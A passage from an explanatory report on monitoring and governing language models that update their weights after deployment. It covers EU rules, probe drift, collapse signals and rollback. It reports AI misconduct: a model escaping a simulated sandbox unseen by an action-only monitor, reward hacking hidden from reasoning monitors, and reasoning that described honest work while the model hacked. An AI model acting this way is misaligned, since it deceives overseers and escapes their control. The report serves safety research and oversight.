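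A frozen model meets the definition trivially, since its region contains only the original weights. The practical question is how much a model can still learn inside a useful region. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on small image classifiers and on classifiers for hate speech and product reviews. It preserved old skills at least as well as earlier methods and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. But the calculated bounds become looser as networks get deeper, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. None of the experiments involved a model that writes long answers.

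These guarantees are consistent with the theorem about black-box tests, which concerns an evaluator who sees only outputs and can't restrict the update. Here, the developer reads the weights and rejects any update that would leave the region.

### Rules for systems that learn after release

The European Union's AI Act explicitly allows for systems that keep learning. In its definition of an AI system, adaptiveness means self-learning that lets a system change while in use, according to the European Commission's page on *Recital 12*. Its rules about changes apply mainly to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in products.

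The European Commission's page on *Recital 128* says that a high-risk system should be treated as a new system and assessed again if it changes in a way that may affect its compliance with the Act. The Commission's page on *Article 43* gives an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance don't require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment.

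It isn't obvious how TTRL could meet that condition. A provider could describe the reward, the number of rounds and any limit on how far the weights may move, but not which answers the model would come to favour, because that depends on future votes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, notes that online learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Sandbox runs or a certified region of weights might help a provider justify such limits, but the provider would still have to decide how wide to set them. Wider limits allow more learning without a new assessment but require more evidence at the start.

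CERRE gives an example of an update that stays within its approved plan but still causes problems in another system. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second system sets its alarms partly based on the first one's risk scores. If the first system's provider recalibrates those scores, the alarms may become less reliable even though the second system hasn't changed.

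According to the European Commission's page on *Article 15*, the Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. TTRL turns a model's outputs into its own training labels, so a regulator could reasonably ask how the developer controls that risk, though the provision doesn't mention labels. According to another recital, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, monitoring after release is key to catching problems in learning systems early.

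Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act. The agreement that CERRE describes delays the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028. In June, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial. A general-purpose chatbot also usually has no initial high-risk assessment to compare a later version with.

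The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to medical devices. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, its guidelines permit planned updates only if the maker can show beforehand that they will be safe.

AI companies mostly tie re-testing to new releases. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examined the public documents of nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that six described substantial re-evaluation for major releases. This makes sense for a company that releases a few models a year, but an update loop can change a model considerably without a new release.

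Abraham and Bucknall propose different requirements for different kinds of change. A large shift in capability or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller drift in behaviour would require new documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or system prompt would have to be recorded in a public log. An update loop could trigger the first two requirements without a new version number. Somebody would still have to choose the thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations.

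### Which model is the provider serving?

All of these rules require someone to know which model the evaluators tested and which one is answering now. Outsiders usually can't establish that, even for models that are supposed to be frozen. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed public documentation from seven model developers and six hosting companies. None gave enough information to connect a published safety evaluation to the system that users reach. The paper also tested some live services and found that behaviour varied with the language of the request, the hosting company and the date. It couldn't identify the cause, because no provider tied its service to a particular tested version.

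Abraham and Bucknall found the same gap among the nine developers they studied. Seven published numerical safety results, but none let an outsider check that the model answering a request was the one in the report. OpenAI, for example, reported GPT-5 results for "gpt-5-thinking" without identifying which of the dated versions in its programming interface they came from. DeepSeek made ten documented releases under the same model name over 19 months. Terms of service at six of the nine developers forbid or could discourage independent benchmarking.

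An audit's figures can go out of date within a year, but the audit may still be a fair guide to the kind of bias to expect. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models tested in the first round, in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name through the same route a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The newer models that replaced the others had the same bias to different degrees.

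Better labelling is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a short code computed from the version's contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that the files haven't changed. The operator of an update loop could attach a hash of the current weights to every answer. A customer could then see whether the assistant was still running the tested checkpoint.

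## What can monitoring detect while the weights change?

The engineering firm can use a hash to identify which version of its assistant wrote an answer, but it has to watch the assistant at work to find out whether that version has gone wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Developers built most monitors for frozen models, and each kind of monitor relies on something that an update loop can change.

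| What the monitor reads | What it takes for granted | What updates can do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and actions | Failures look like the ones developers prepared for | Produce new kinds of failure |
| Written reasoning | The text reflects how the model reaches its answer | Reward text that hides the real reason |
| Internal activations | The same pattern keeps the same meaning | Move the pattern |
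| Votes and rewards | A higher score means better work | Raise the score while accuracy falls |
| Weight changes | Somebody can translate them into behaviour | Mix thousands of small changes together |

A filter that reads only the assistant's answers depends least on the assistant's weights, because it is a separate program. If the firm instead asks the assistant to check its own answers, every update also changes the checker.

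### Monitors that read activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to detect, for example, a harmful request. Probes take little compute to run and can raise an alarm before the model has written anything, but each one is fitted to a particular set of weights.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that look unsafe. Duan then updated the models in 12 ways without changing the probes, and measured the probes again. With six network layers and five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 test cells.

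Duan measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random example of its target higher than a random example of anything else. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop and treated any probe that ended below 0.70 as unusable.

| Type of update | Big drop | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing the weights less precisely) | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
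| LoRA (fine-tuning through a small set of added weights) | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the main weights | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA (LoRA on a quantized model) | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The probe's subject mattered almost as much as the type of update. Probes for personal information had a big drop in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the distinction between unsafe and merely suspicious. Some of the fine-tuning had taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may partly explain the 57%. But fine-tuning on refusals did little damage to the probes for unsafe requests, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the monitor for it.

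AUC can understate the damage an operator would see. When Duan set the harmful-request probes to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, the typical probe caught 10 percentage points fewer harmful prompts after an update.

Duan could partly predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the update. For a type of update absent from the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best prediction from simple averages. The advantage almost disappeared for a new model, but this was a hard test because the study included only two models. A predictor this accurate can help an operator decide which probes to recheck first, but the operator still needs to recheck them.

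Repair was surprisingly cheap. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the original and updated models, then fitted a map *A* that turned the new activations back into something like the old ones. If *h* is the old probe and φ′(*x*) the updated model's activations on prompt *x*, the repaired monitor is

$$h\left(A\,\phi'(x)\right)$$

In a separate set of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. Recovering half the lost AUC counted as a repair, which is a lenient standard, but the personal-information probes returned to about 0.86, their starting value. The updates had evidently moved the information inside the network without destroying it.

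Each of the 12 conditions was either compression or a single round of fine-tuning on data that somebody had chosen, so none resembled self-rewarded learning. TTRL is closer to the fine-tuning, so an operator should expect some probes to lose accuracy, but nobody appears to have measured how many. The repair also suits an update loop less well than a one-off update. A fitted map may be out of date within hours, and Duan's predictor used the purpose of each update, which an operator of TTRL can't know in advance. Still, refitting the map needs no labels, so a program could do it automatically as long as the operator has kept the original model.

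### Signals that need no correct answers

The update loop produces a second source of evidence at no extra cost, because it collects votes anyway. The simplest signal is the share of samples that give the leading answer, which Lin and colleagues call the match rate. Answer entropy uses the whole spread of answers. If *p*<sub>a</sub> is the share of samples that give answer *a*, then

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

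Entropy is zero when every sample agrees and rises as the answers become more varied. The table shows both measures for the earlier problem, in which the answer 12 got three votes and 15 got two.

| Round | Votes for 12 | Votes for 15 | Match rate | Entropy (bits) | Accuracy if 12 is right | Accuracy if 15 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 38% | 2.16 | 38% | 25% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 63% | 1.55 | 63% | 13% |
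| 3 | 8 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0% |

An operator without an answer key can see every column except the last two. The visible columns can be the same whether the model has learned to solve the problem or lost the ability to solve it, so the operator can't distinguish the two cases by setting any threshold for agreement.

The history of the votes provides a little more. Lin and colleagues also track the flip rate, the share of recent rounds in which the majority answer changed. Over the last *W* rounds up to round *t*, it is

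$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t} \mathbf{1}\left[y^*_s \ne y^*_{s-1}\right]$$

where *y*\*<sub>s</sub> is the majority answer in round *s*, and each term is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't. In their runs, the flip rate usually rose while answers were competing and fell when one took over, and only then did measured accuracy begin to drop. With Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% once it had collapsed. (Those figures presumably cover only the problems at risk, since the model's overall accuracy was around 50%.)

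The flip rate also falls when the right answer wins, so a fall is better treated as a reason for caution than as proof that the model has settled on a wrong answer. Lin and colleagues' repair, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate this way. The program marks a problem as high-risk if the problem has enough history, its answers once competed, and its recent match rate is high. It then skips some of the updates on these problems, up to a quarter of all problems in any round. Some of the skipped problems will be ones the model has got right, but this does little harm, because the model has little left to learn from a problem on which nearly all its samples agree.

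Comparing answers across problems can reveal the most extreme kind of collapse, in which the model gives the same answer to every problem. If the model has settled on a different answer to each of 30 problems, the entropy within each problem is zero, but the entropy of the pooled answers is log₂(30), or about 4.9 bits. If the model answers 0 every time, the pooled entropy is also zero. This test can't distinguish 30 right answers from 30 different wrong ones.

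Stock phrases that spread across unrelated problems, as in some of Khattar and colleagues' runs, are a similar warning. A program can count long phrases that recur in responses to different questions. It should exclude refusals, and it should check the final answers separately, because in some collapsed models the problem was visible only there.

### Drift on a fixed test set

The drift statistic from *RADE*, the share of standard requests whose type of outcome changes between versions, can reveal changes that cancel out in an average. Suppose the firm keeps 200 standard requests. After a day of updates, the assistant refuses 6 that it used to answer and answers 4 that it used to refuse:

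$$D = \frac{6 + 4}{200} = 5\%$$

The overall refusal rate has changed by only one percentage point. Somebody should read the four new answers first, because the assistant may have been right to withhold them.

If the firm also compares final answers, some will differ because of random sampling, even without an update. If a model answers 12 on 60% of attempts and 15 on the rest, two of its answers will differ 48% of the time. The firm should measure this background disagreement first, or compare the majority answers from many samples. Comparing answers with the previous day's can't reveal a collapse that is already complete, because the model then gives the same answers every day.

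*RADE* recommends also testing each update on some unfamiliar requests, because a fixed set can only show changes in what it contains. If the firm can afford a few hundred problems with known answers, kept out of the update loop, they would be more useful than any of the label-free signals. They would probably reveal a drop of ten percentage points in overall accuracy, but wouldn't show that the assistant had settled on the wrong answer to one particular bridge calculation.

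### Written reasoning

Operators commonly use one AI agent to monitor another. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), these monitors read both the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

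凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working. Earlier models had managed only problems worth about 6 minutes. It also reports on a test in which researchers told models to escape from a weak simulated sandbox. In 45% of its attempts, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. Earlier models did so in under 15% of theirs. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused, and the researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

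Those results concern frozen models. An update loop adds the risk that the reward changes what the model writes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In one small training run, unconnected with any released model, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) also applied to the written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring program had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the text was probably responsible.

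OpenAI had seen the same thing when it deliberately trained a model against a monitor of its written reasoning. *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, reports that moderate training of this kind improved the model, but too much taught it to hide its intentions and keep hacking. Companies also do this by mistake. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of the reasoning texts to the reward function while it was training Claude Mythos. The error also affected two earlier models, and no one noticed it for a long time. An update loop that runs unattended would give people fewer chances to notice such errors.

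*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes predicting whether training will make a model's reasoning hard to read by checking whether the reward on the reasoning text is aligned with the reward on the outcome, unrelated to it, or in conflict with it. In one task, a model had to track a series of coin flips. A length penalty conflicted with writing out the steps, and the model began to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with certainty. Aligned and unrelated rewards left the reasoning readable.

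Plain TTRL scores only the final answer, so it puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, but several proposed repairs do. CoRE gives more weight to responses whose reasoning is similar, and SCOPE gives more weight to those whose steps the model wrote with confidence. Suppose the model guesses a number at the fourth step of two solutions but says so in only one. If admitting the guess lowers the model's measured confidence, that solution gets a smaller reward, and the model learns to stop admitting guesses while still making them. No published TTRL experiment seems to have tested for this, but it is the kind of conflict identified as a risk in the framework.

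Leaving the reasoning unscored may not be enough to keep it informative. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a KL penalty to training. The model still learned to hack, but its reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. Perhaps the penalty discouraged the model from writing anything that the original model wouldn't have written. If so, limiting how far an updating model can drift from its tested version could also make its reasoning less informative.

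### Reading the weight changes directly

An operator of an update loop has an exact record of what changed, which most monitors lack. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives billions of small numbers. Their overall size shows how much the weights changed, but not what the model learned.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe such changes in words. They made many fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a known change, and used them to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. With the adapter attached, another fine-tuned version of the same model describes how it has changed. The descriptions were accurate in two trial settings, one with hidden behaviours and one with newly learned facts.

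*Imprint Reader* (2026) instead uses a single complete model for all the reading. The model adds a weight update to its own weights, then describes the fact or behaviour associated with that update. According to the paper, earlier methods for describing weight changes in words worked only in narrow settings and were prone to hallucination. The paper reports both successes and limits for its own method.

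An updating assistant would be a much harder case. In both projects, researchers designed the updates to add something definite, such as a fact or a habit. A TTRL update combines small changes from many problems and mostly makes the model more consistent at things it could already do. The only true description of part of it may be "more likely to answer 12 to this question". Neither project appears to have tested updates from a self-generated reward. For now, an operator could use these descriptions to decide what to test, but should check each one against the model's behaviour before accepting it.

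*Imprint Reader* can also estimate how far an update is from a desired behaviour, in a form that a training program can use to adjust the update. But training against the reader in an update loop could produce updates that score well without producing the desired behaviour, much as training against a reasoning monitor produced reasoning that only looked honest.

### Logs, rollback and stopping

The operator needs a way to respond to whatever a monitor detects. Chen and colleagues describe learning in deployment as separate steps in which a system proposes, selects and commits an update. Keeping these steps separate in practice would let the operator train a copy of the assistant, test it, and replace the working version only if the copy passes. *RADE* suggests a slower process, in which new information would first go into written memory, where someone can correct or delete it, and only what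 proved stable would go into the weights.

A useful log would record, for each update, the problems, the sampled answers, the votes, the settings and a hash of the resulting weights. Saving the weights themselves takes more space. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each fills 14 gigabytes, so saving it after each of 1,000 daily updates would take 14 terabytes a day. The firm could save every hundredth version and use the log to reconstruct the versions in between, if rerunning the training program gives exactly the same result.

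Restoring an old checkpoint undoes only the changes to the weights. Engineers may already have used the wrong answers, and the assistant's notes or practice problems may still contain them. Chen and colleagues point out that a repair has to cover every place where the bad influence could become active again, while one successful path is enough to demonstrate an attack. Resuming the loop may also bring the fault straight back, because a wrong answer that was ahead at the restored checkpoint will probably win the votes again. The firm would have to drop the problem or find an outside check for it.

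A stop rule acts earlier. The simplest ends training after a fixed number of rounds, and a more responsive one ends it when drift passes a limit or when the flip rate falls sharply on many problems at once. Reward can't be used to decide when to stop, because in the long runs by He and colleagues it kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. Any limit involves a guess, because settings that stop a collapse early will sometimes stop a model that is still improving.

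All of these measures are weaker when the updates happen within a single task. If the assistant reloads its original weights after each problem, a nightly test would miss the updates entirely, because the version that wrote the answer would no longer exist. Testing after every update would take much more computation than the updates do. One round of TTRL on one problem takes 64 samples, so asking 1,000 test questions after each round would need about 16 times as much sampling as the training itself. The firm could ask a few dozen test questions each round and run the full set only before displaying an answer, but the smaller test will miss anything rare.

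Timing matters more if the system can act. A mathematics assistant only produces answers, so the firm can check each one before releasing it. A coding agent that updates its weights partway through a job may already have deleted files using its earlier weights. Its operator could let it keep learning but block irreversible actions until the current weights pass a test, though the agent would lose some of the speed that made it attractive.
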